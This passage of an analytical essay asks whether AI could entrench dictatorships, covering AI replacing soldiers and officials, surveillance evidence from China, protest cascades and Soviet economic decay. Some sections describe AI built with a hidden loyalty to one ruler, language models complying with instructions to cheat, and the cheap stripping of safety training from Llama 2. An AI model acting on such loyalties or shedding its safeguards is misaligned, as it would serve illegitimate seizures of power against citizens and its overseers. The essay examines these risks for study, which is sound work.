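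Opponents can try to encourage defections. Nennstiel (2025) reviews what makes security forces disobey and discusses friendly contact with them, making them expect worse consequences for using violence, and making disobedience easier in practice. Peace Science Digest suggests that foreign governments could help defectors escape. None of these methods works on machines, though a crowd might be able to jam a drone or win over its operator.

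### Replacing personnel with loyal AI

The most detailed argument that AI would remove this weakness is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that surpasses human experts, together with robots that can do physical work, could take over those jobs. The AI's makers could train it to put one person's orders first. That person could then seize or keep power without persuading anyone, and could even replace the allies who had helped him.

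Control of a few automated units might be enough for a coup, even if the rest of the army were not automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Davidson and his co-authors worry mainly about democracies, where someone would first have to get such systems past lawyers, legislators and the press. They think a crisis could make this easier. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. They also describe how a developer could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, or how someone could hack them after deployment. An established dictator would have an easier time, since he can order that the machines obey him.

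The argument holds only if machines can do the work, they obey orders that people would refuse, and the ruler doesn't need other people to keep them running. Political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security expert Bruce Schneier mostly dispute the last condition.

### Watching subordinates or replacing them

*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) starts with the protest of Marina Ovsyannikova, a Russian state television editor who ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An AI newsreader would never have made such a protest. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) quotes her as pleased that they need no salary and that the police will not search their homes.

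Gunitsky distinguishes replacing subordinates in this way from monitoring them more closely. His example of monitoring is a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, and Gunitsky thinks this was probably because it worked too well.

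*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026) focuses more on the danger of monitoring. Civil servants can resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking or withholding cooperation, because politicians cannot see everything officials do or think. AI can combine records from previously separate systems, which makes it easier to identify disloyal officials and punish them in large numbers. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for officials. That could help in a democracy whose leaders are becoming authoritarian, but an established dictator can ignore such laws.

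The history of Zero Trust is only partly reassuring. Officials defeated the system by acting together through the local governments that were supposed to use it. A determined national leader could have kept it running from the capital, as long as he had people there to read its reports and make arrests. The system also targeted corruption, which many officials had an interest in protecting. They might be slower to unite to defend a colleague who leaked documents to the opposition.

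Some governments want to replace officials with AI. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of federal government operations within two years. These are only ambitions so far, and much of this work has little to do with repression. Automating tasks such as issuing building permits would do little to reduce a regime's dependence on people who could refuse an order to shoot.

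Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that the engineers who maintain such systems become "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes overthrew them. They could delay an alert or make a recognition system fail when it suited them, and the ruler would not know enough to notice. This is shirking by a much smaller group. Russia already treats its programmers carefully. After many left in 2022, the government gave those who stayed protection from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

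Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will have to rent their best AI from foreign companies. Rulers have used foreign guards for centuries, partly because outsiders have few local allies to plot with. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince about half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion. But a foreign AI supplier must also obey its own government. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month.

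Davidson and his co-authors would reply that AI can replace the engineers too. Gunitsky assumes that this will not happen in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him it soon would. Programming is one of the things AI already does best, so a ruler will probably need fewer engineers. But the few who remained would be harder to replace, and the ruler would stop depending on them only if he could trust AI systems to maintain one another.

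### What machines can do in 2026

Machines are far better at surveillance than at making arrests. CNAS (2020) pointed out that digital surveillance needs far fewer people than the Stasi's methods, and that citizens who expect to be watched change their behaviour without any use of force. Automation has since spread to more of the work of enforcers. The Insider reports, for example, that Chinese prisons are testing AI cameras that track inmates' emotional state.

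Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance can identify offenders, but the state still needs people to arrest them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Better surveillance might even give the police more work, because it finds more offenders than they can arrest.

Robots are nowhere near ready to take over that work. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, and hardly any were fit for police duty. China sent more than 20 times that many troops to Beijing in 1989. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, a robot that could do the job would be cheaper than almost any policeman.

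Killing is much easier to automate. Ukraine built more than two million drones in 2024. In July 2025 one of its brigades reported that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. A ruler willing to massacre a crowd could do it today with far fewer people than in 1989. Those people would still have to arm, launch and repair the machines, but they would not face the crowd, and nobody in it could talk to them.

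So current technology helps a ruler most with the rare, extreme orders that human soldiers are most likely to refuse, and least with everyday control of the streets. A government that wants people to keep working and paying taxes can't use drones against every labor strike, so it still needs police, at least until robots improve a great deal.

### Whether AI obeys more readily than people

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting the result of a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When they instead had a machine report it, and could set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit without having to tell it to lie, only 12–16% stayed honest.

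The researchers also compared how people and language models responded to written instructions. People often refused instructions to cheat outright for somebody else, even though refusing cost them money. The language models were far more likely to comply. Explicit warnings against cheating on the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Delegation could therefore weaken restraint, since the person giving the order feels less responsible and the agent objects less. But the experiments tested cheating for small sums, which is very different from shooting protesters. They also used older models than today's, and the human participants had nothing to fear if they refused. People obey much more under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them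 to continue.

How readily an AI system obeys depends largely on how its makers train it. Davidson and his co-authors note that militaries design their current AI systems only to follow instructions and leave the legal judgement to human operators. Such a system would not refuse an order as Xu Qinxian did. Copies of one model also tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so an army of them would lack the variety among human soldiers that makes it likely some will refuse. But if the model did refuse, the ruler could lose the whole army at once.

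### Models that refuse illegitimate orders

Some developers want AI systems to be able to refuse orders, as people can. The constitution that Anthropic published for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. It says Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

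Under the constitution, Claude may decline to help but should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining, because a model with mistaken values could do great harm in these ways. Declining in this way is close to what Xu's lawyer called "passive non-execution". But whoever controls the model can replace it with a more obedient one, as China's leaders replaced Xu.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders that break the law, to prevent "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their principal and indifferent to the law. A legal rule is clearer than a general appeal to legitimacy, and courts can help interpret it. Such a rule would work best where the law still binds the government. In China in 1989, the law supported the people who gave the order. Xu complained that the prosecutors were stretching a wartime offence to fit his case,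 but the court convicted him. An AI general that followed Chinese law as the courts interpreted it would have led the troops into Beijing.

A ruler who controls a model's training has little reason to leave such refusals in place, and they are cheap to remove. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a large open model, for less than $200. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but a government with its own engineers could instead train a model without them.

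A ruler would find it harder to remove refusals from a model he rents, because the supplier keeps the model and can monitor its use. He might then have to choose between a stronger foreign system that could refuse his orders and a weaker one of his own, though the weaker one might be good enough to put down a protest.

Rules against helping with a coup are most useful before anyone has complete control. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these rules on the way to power. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one command enough of it to stage a coup. A leader would then have to defeat several safeguards while soldiers, judges and engineers could still see what he was doing and refuse to help.

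## Hidden dissent and what surveillance can reveal

Soldiers and machines can suppress a ruler's opponents only if someone can identify them. In a dictatorship this is hard, because people who detest the ruler clap at his rallies and tell officials they are content. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one wants in private, usually because honesty is dangerous. It hides opponents from the police and from one another, so a person who detests the ruler may believe he is almost alone even when discontent is widespread.

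### How a revolt can surprise everyone

In Kuran's account of sudden revolts, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he will join. Imagine ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person protests whatever the others do. Everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so he stays alone and probably goes to prison. Suppose a rise in food prices makes one of the two people with a threshold of 2 slightly angrier, and her threshold drops to 1. She joins him, and because there are now two protesters, the other person with a threshold of 2 joins as well. That makes three, and the process, called a cascade, continues until all ten are in the street.

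The average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, so even a poll that everyone answered honestly would have shown almost no change. A ruler who knew every threshold exactly could have had the angrier woman arrested in time, and the protest would have stopped at one person. But if his estimates were often wrong by one, he couldn't tell a quiet country from one about to revolt. People may not know their own thresholds either, until they see a crowd and have to decide whether to join.

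### East Germany in 1989

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informers in 1989, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. It knew the organised opposition well. A Stasi report that June counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. At the end of August the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it was not.

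In early September about a thousand people gathered outside a church in Leipzig after Monday prayers. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the security forces held back. Within four weeks the Monday crowds had grown to several hundred thousand, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues that East Germans discovered how widespread the discontent was only when they saw the size of the crowds. In a survey a few months later, about three-quarters of respondents said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

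The informers had found the 2,500 activists, but most of the 70,000 marchers did not belong to any group that an informer could join. Better information might not have saved the regime. The Stasi had lists of tens of thousands of people to detain or watch in an emergency, but never acted on them. Hungary had opened its border to the West, which let East Germans leave in large numbers, and the Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not rescue the government. East Germany is therefore good evidence that a regime can watch its known opponents closely and still miss a revolt, but weaker evidence that a lack of information brought the regime down.

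### The dictator's dilemma

Preference falsification also misleads the ruler. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that the more people fear a dictator, the less he knows about what they think, and so the more reason he has to be afraid. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The usual example is Ceaușescu, who expected cheers from his last crowd in Bucharest.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?*, test this reasoning with a formal model. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, but neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see whether the public appears to support him. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If both sides start out thinking that he is popular with probability *p*, then after hearing cheers they should put that probability at

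p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler next decides whether to call out his security forces. This costs him less in a more repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not called out his forces.

Suppose *p*, the chance that the ruler is popular, is 0.3, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks he is more than 40% likely to be unpopular. In a mild regime, where *q*, the chance that an unpopular ruler is cheered anyway, is 0.2, cheers lower the chance that he is unpopular from 70% to 32%, and the opposition stays at home. In a harsher regime, where *q* is 0.5, the chance falls only to 54%, so the opposition will challenge him unless he calls out his forces. He can pay for that, perhaps needlessly, or save the money and lose power if the cheers were false. In an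 extremely repressive regime he learns even less from the cheers, but calling out the forces costs so little that he always does it, and he survives.

So Wintrobe was only partly right. Very repressive rulers know little about their popularity, but in this model they are safe. The rulers who gamble and sometimes lose are moderately repressive. The model assumes that forces obey once the ruler calls them out, so it leaves out soldiers who refuse to fire.

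Partly rigged elections can ease the dilemma. If the ruler always wins when he is popular and sometimes loses when he isn't, a victory is some evidence of his popularity and can discourage a challenge. In the example with *q* at 0.5, his chance of surviving without calling out his forces would rise from 46% to 77% under the best-designed election. Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that manipulating information in this way can allow more repression. Their earlier working paper, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024), adds that this holds when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build. Where building one is easy, elections may replace some repression.

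AI could make policing cheap enough for the ruler to keep his forces on alert all the time, and then he would hardly need to know whether he was popular. It could also give him better information, so that he would know when he could safely save that expense.

### Evidence from China that surveillance works

The best evidence comes from China, where the authorities introduced surveillance systems in some places before others. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, a police network that links population databases with internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

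Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has to keep everyone fairly happy by spending on clinics, schools and farms. Once the police can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone happy. Surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less spending on public services.

To test this, Xu compared counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 with counties in some 280 prefectures that finished later. Spending on public security rose 11.6% more in the early group. With a second method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, the difference was 3.6%. Xu also studied about 660 counties that tried out street-camera systems between 2008 and 2012. The average county recorded 0.13 political prisoners a year, and counties with the cameras recorded 0.1 more than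 other counties, nearly doubling the usual level. Their hospital bed numbers and farm output were 2.4% to 12% lower than they would otherwise have been.

The gap in political prisoners had closed by 2017. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because dissidents had learned to hide. Some of the extra spending may also have paid for running the system. One extra prisoner per ten counties each year is a small number to base a theory on, and more arrests don't prove that a regime is safer.

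*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured unrest directly, using 9,267 reports of protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It matched these with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), local police purchases of the technology rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

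Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used weather to get around this problem. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given place, and officials don't control those conditions. Weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police's existing stock of facial-recognition AI was one standard deviation larger. The effect was about half as large where police had bought more AI together with more high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

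AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect either, so the result is less likely to reflect merely that well-run cities buy more technology. The police forces that bought AI later hired fewer people, and more of the recruits did desk work.

Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so something else about the police in these places could explain part of the effect. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability. A fall in local incidents could make a national revolt less likely, or it could mean that people are just as angry but will not act until a larger occasion.

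### Other dictatorships

Cross-national evidence is thinner. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright reported in 2020 that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had, on average, used significantly more digital repression, which includes internet shutdowns and online censorship as well as surveillance. But rich, well-organised states can afford more of these tools and are harder to overthrow anyway, so the comparison cannot show how much the tools contributed to survival. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, which reviews this kind of research, calls for more comparative studies and better theory.

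New technology can help activists as well as regimes, and theory alone does not settle which side gains more. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) includes both effects in a formal model and finds that technology may still strengthen a regime, because it helps the police stop opposition before it becomes visible.

Even if AI prevented many revolts, a regime might last only a little longer, because the other dangers would remain. If uprisings made up a quarter of the average dictatorship's yearly risk of collapse and AI prevented half of them, the dictatorship's expected life would rise from 20 years to 23.

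### How repression spoils the data

AI learns to recognize dissent from examples, but frightened people provide few. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially in political crises, when people suddenly write things they had kept to themselves.

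*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a real censorship model from a Chinese company. Training on more Weibo posts hardly improved accuracy, because they had the same gaps as the first batch. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly, which means that censors in China benefit from free speech abroad.

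Yang also argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. This now seems too strong, because large language models learn from text from all over the world, including much that Chinese censors would delete. They therefore start with some of the outside material that helped in Yang's experiment. China has already taken an interest in them. TechCrunch obtained a leaked dataset for training a language model to censor, and Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, called it clear evidence that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use such models for repression.

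After a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing in September 2025 whether people might live to 150, a user of the messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about immortality, and the message never arrived. But Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is more hopeful. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) argues that people keep inventing puns and code words, and that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". Posts on Western platforms help censors less with these, because slang inside China is different.

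Law's claim fits keyword filters better than current language models, which can often work out a new joke from its context. The models reveal less about people who write nothing. Jennifer Pan of Stanford says in an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, published as *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that language models also produce a lot of new text that censors have to sift. She does not know whether the censors' work will become easier on balance.

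### False alarms and missed threats

Suppose a government scans 100 million people for 10,000 plotters, using a system that correctly flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system flags 9,900 plotters and 999,900 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged are plotters.

The government could demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If that lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1% but also lowered the detection rate to 80%, about 100,000 innocent people would come under suspicion instead of a million, and 2,000 plotters would escape instead of 100. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. False alarms waste police time and turn loyal people into enemies, while missed threats can bring down the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten their controls until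 people protest, loosen them abruptly and then tighten them again.

They argue that better AI will never remove the problem, because plotters are rare, people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials distort the data to please their superiors. They say no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. But error rates can change even though the base rate is fixed, and follow-up checks greatly change the result, as the table shows.

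| Method | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1% false alarms | 9,900 | 999,900 | 1% |
| One better check, 0.01% false alarms | 9,900 | 9,999 | 50% |
| Two independent checks, 1% false alarms each | 9,801 | 9,999 | 50% |
| Three independent checks, 1% false alarms each | 9,703 | 100 | 99% |
| Two checks, where the second clears only half the innocent | 9,801 | 499,950 | 2% |

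The second and third checks in the table apply only to people whom the earlier ones flagged. They clear people who were wrongly flagged only when they don't repeat the earlier checks' mistakes. Every check may wrongly flag a man who jokes about the ruler, meets a dissident cousin and turns off his phone to save the battery.

### Who checks the alerts

In China, people still do much of the checking. According to Law, AI tools filter posts first and leave the ambiguous ones to human censors. Leaked documents on the surveillance systems that China exports show that analysts likewise review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide how to respond. The state also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the system under Xi as merging digital technology with these grassroots organisations.

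All this is expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan, almost $200 billion, on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget. But checking false alarms need not take many officers. If each of the million alerts in the example took an officer one hour, about 500 officers could check the whole list in a year. The Stasi employed 91,000 people in East Germany, which had a much smaller population. The work becomes a serious burden only if the system keeps making new mistakes. A new list of a million people every week would need about 26,000 officers.

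Language models could do most of this reading. Suppose each of the 100 million people produces 10,000 words of messages, posts and calls a day, and a model can read a million words for ten cents. Reading everything would cost about $37 million a year, a small sum for a large state. The model could compare a suspicious remark with years of the same person's messages and drop most of the false alarms before an officer saw them. If people also confided in AI assistants and the state could read those conversations, it would learn things they never posted.

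A ruler would still have trouble finding out whether the system worked. To know that its false-alarm rate was 0.01% rather than 1%, he would need a large group of people whose guilt or innocence he had established independently. Police who extract confessions can make almost any alert look correct. Human review does not guarantee a check either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by police, armed forces and other authorities in democracies and autocracies, and finds that safeguards relying on human oversight fail when users do not follow them.

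Plotters can also avoid leaving a digital record. If half of them met in person and left their phones at home, a system that read every message perfectly would still miss 5,000 of the 10,000. Their idle phones would expose some of them, but would also cast suspicion on many people who had gone for a walk without their phones.

Some rulers hardly mind false alarms. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out suspicious people, most of them from the Uyghur minority. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to detention camps. They accepted an enormous number of false alarms and no revolt followed, but they were targeting a minority with little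 power in a region full of police. Treating all of China this way would be far more dangerous for the party and would ruin the country's economy.

The hardest cases for any such system are people who are not plotting. Most of the 70,000 people who later marched in Leipzig had not conspired, so nobody could have flagged them as conspirators in August 1989. An AI that read everyone's messages might have detected how angry they were, and a ruler could have responded with concessions or more police. But to predict the outcome in the threshold example, he would have needed to distinguish an average of 4.6 from one of 4.5, and to know who stood next to whom. AI will probably become good at estimating how discontented a city is, but it is much less likely to predict the day when discontented people learn how many others feel the same way.

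### The protests of November 2022

A cascade happened in China despite one of the most advanced surveillance systems in the world. By 2022 the government had spent almost three years enforcing its zero-Covid policy with lockdowns and a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red code. A red code could confine someone to their home. That summer, officials in Henan province turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian use this case to show how a false alarm, here a deliberate one, can discredit a whole system.

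In October a lone protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge, denouncing the lockdowns and calling Xi a dictator. Few people followed him into the streets. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had stopped them from escaping. Within days people were protesting in cities across the country. Many held up blank sheets of white paper, which had no words for censors to search for, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. The fire had angered people across the country at the same time, and they knew that others had heard about it too.

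The surveillance system did not prevent the protests, but it helped the police afterwards. Officers filled the streets, searched phones for foreign apps and used phone signals to trace people who had been near the protests. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions, the grievance that had united people. Protest was probably not the only reason, since the economy was suffering and the virus was already spreading too fast to contain. The party then detained some of the protesters it had identified through surveillance and censored discussion of the protests.

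Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the AI cameras Iran's government had installed to catch women without headscarves did not stop millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. They attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

Protest in China has continued since 2022. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites counts by the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, showing that incidents have kept rising as surveillance has grown. Most protests concern matters such as unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, and the Communist Party may even learn from them if it can settle them one at a time. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that there might have been many more protests without surveillance, so the rising count doesn't contradict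 the finding of Beraja and colleagues that AI can reduce unrest.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI may do more for new autocrats than for established ones like China's leaders, who already had a dense network of people watching their neighbours. A government that could never have built such a network can now buy cameras and software as a package. But the package does not include the local officials and police who act on the alerts in China.

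## Economic decay and the need for a productive population

A ruler who can find and crush his opponents still needs an economy that can fund the cameras, informers and soldiers he uses to do it. The idea that economic weakness brings dictators down combines three claims: command economies, in which the state decides what to produce, stagnate; economic crises topple regimes; and rulers have to make concessions to people whose work and taxes they need. Any of these could be true without the others, and AI would affect each one differently.

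### Why command economies stagnated

Planners in Moscow decided how much steel, coal and cloth Soviet factories should make, and these decisions depended on one another. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and the rest of the country needs 100 tonnes of each. The planners must find outputs of steel (*s*) and coal (*c*) that satisfy

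s = 100 + 0.1c and c = 100 + 0.2s

The answer is about 112 tonnes of steel and 122 tonnes of coal. But the Soviet economy had about 12 million different products, according to the economist Alec Nove. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete plan for the next year.

Even unlimited computing power would have left the planners short of information. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without a market in machines and raw materials, nobody can tell whether steel is worth more in a bridge or a tractor. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that the knowledge required for a good plan is scattered among millions of people, each familiar with a particular machine, field or customer. When tin becomes scarce in a market, its price rises and buyers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce. The Polish economist Oskar Lange had replied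 to Mises that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them wherever shortages appeared.

Lange's answer did little about incentives. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting targets, and planners based next year's target on this year's output. Managers who showed that their factories could make more would get harder targets, so managers hid spare capacity and exaggerated their needs. If the manager of the steelworks in the example claims to need 0.3 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel, the planners will order 134 tonnes of coal instead of 122, even if their arithmetic is correct. Firms also had little reason to cut costs, because the state usually covered their losses.

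Such an economy can grow fast for a while by moving peasants into new factories. According to Western estimates that the economist Gur Ofer collected in 1987, Soviet output grew by 5.7% a year in the 1950s, 5.2% in the 1960s, 3.7% in the early 1970s and 2.0% in the early 1980s. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who distrusted the official statistics, estimated that growth in the early 1980s was below 1%. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer later calculated that, after allowing for the country's high investment and schooling, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world.

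A stagnant economy can still support an excellent secret police. Caplan points out in an Econlib post that communist regimes gave people poor incentives to make consumer goods but good incentives in the sectors the leaders cared about, such as the armed forces, border guards, athletics and space programmes. Performance in those sectors was often world-class. Dictatorships can also give up central planning, as China did after 1978, and grow quickly under the same ruling party. However, severe slumps do seem to last longer under autocracy than under democracy, and stagnation under autocracy can turn into collapse, according to *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (Imam and Temple, 2023).

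### From stagnation to the Soviet collapse

In 1985 the Soviet economy was growing slowly, and there was no mass unrest. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader that March, wanted to revive the economy. World oil prices roughly halved in 1986, which cut export earnings, and his campaign against alcohol cost the state a large source of revenue. From 1988 a new law let state firms decide more of their own output and wages, while the government still fixed most prices and covered losses. Managers raised wages. The budget deficit grew from about 2% of GDP in 1985 to about 9% in 1988, and the government printed money to cover it. Since most prices could not rise, people used the extra money to buy up what was in the shops, and shelves went empty.

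Gorbachev had meanwhile allowed open criticism and, in 1989, partly free elections, so angry people could organise. Hundreds of thousands of miners went on strike that July, and their demands included soap. In March 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly of power. The governments of the Soviet republics, above all Boris Yeltsin's in Russia, claimed control of local resources and withheld taxes from Moscow. A coup by hardliners in August 1991 failed within three days, and the Soviet Union broke up in December.

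Economic stagnation brought down the Soviet regime indirectly, by leading Gorbachev to try reforms that turned a slow decline into a crisis and weakened the controls that might have contained it. Caplan thinks that Gorbachev did not see the danger until only mass killing could have kept him in power, and that he was too squeamish for that. A leader with no interest in reform could probably have kept the system going for years longer.

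### Whether crises bring regimes down

Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, found that studies were almost evenly divided on whether economic crisis is linked to regime breakdown, although many political scientists have treated the link as an established fact. In his account, a crisis makes people unhappy, they blame the regime, some of them organise a revolt or a coup, and the regime resists or falls. The process can stop at any of these steps. Long slumps and high inflation are the most dangerous to regimes, while sudden shocks and banking crises do less damage. But Mobutu Sese Seko in Congo and Paul Biya in Cameroon each kept power through a recession of seven years or more.

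Part of the disagreement comes from a mistake that Geddes and colleagues found in Przeworski's book, which treated a dictatorship as over only when democracy replaced it. Suppose 5 out of 100 dictatorships fall in a normal year and 10 out of 100 in a slump, and two become democracies each time. A researcher who counts only new democracies will find a rate of 2% in both years and miss that the risk of falling doubled in the slump. The breakdowns left out of such a count disproportionately involve military and personalist regimes in poorer countries.

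Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014), in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, studied 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004 and separated the breakdown of an autocracy from the transition to democracy that may follow. Economic crises made breakdown more likely, and having democratic neighbours made it more likely that democracy followed. Because political trouble can also cause a slump, they used rainfall to isolate changes in growth that politics did not cause. Burke (2011), in *Economic growth and political survival*, took a similar approach with weather, export prices and trading partners' incomes in 160 countries. Faster growth helped leaders stay in office in both autocracies and democracies.

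If AI kept a dictatorship's economy growing, it would probably lower the risk of collapse, at least for a time. The longer-run effect is less clear. Treisman (2012) finds that higher income leads to more democratic government after 10 to 20 years, usually once the incumbent has left office. An AI boom might therefore protect a ruler but leave his successor with a richer, more demanding population. But this pattern comes from countries that grew rich mostly through their people's work, and it might not hold where machines did the work.

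### North Korea's famine

Economic failure is not enough to end a totalitarian regime, as North Korea's survival through the 1990s shows. The country had relied on cheap Soviet oil and fertiliser, and it lost them when the Soviet Union collapsed. Harvests shrank, floods worsened the shortage in 1995, and the state stopped delivering most of the rations that city-dwellers depended on. Careful estimates of the deaths range from about 600,000 to one million, in a population of roughly 22 million.

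No large uprising followed. North Koreans had no independent unions, churches or parties to organise through, and starving people spend their days looking for food. The regime put the army and the capital first. Officers in the hard-hit north-east reportedly plotted a coup in 1995, and the leadership broke up their unit. Foreign donors, including South Korea and the United States, eventually fed perhaps a third of the population. The regime tolerated illegal markets, where people traded what they grew, made or smuggled from China.

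China's communists had survived an even worse famine in 1959–1961, which killed tens of millions. Both cases suggest that a regime with loyal forces and no organised rivals can outlast almost any amount of hardship, but neither shows that it can do without an economy. North Korea received foreign food, and its leaders gave up some control over trade. Most other communist regimes collapsed. Of the 16 countries that Geddes and colleagues count as communist in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, one fell to warlords, five became democracies, and five kept their regimes.

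### What rulers concede to people they need

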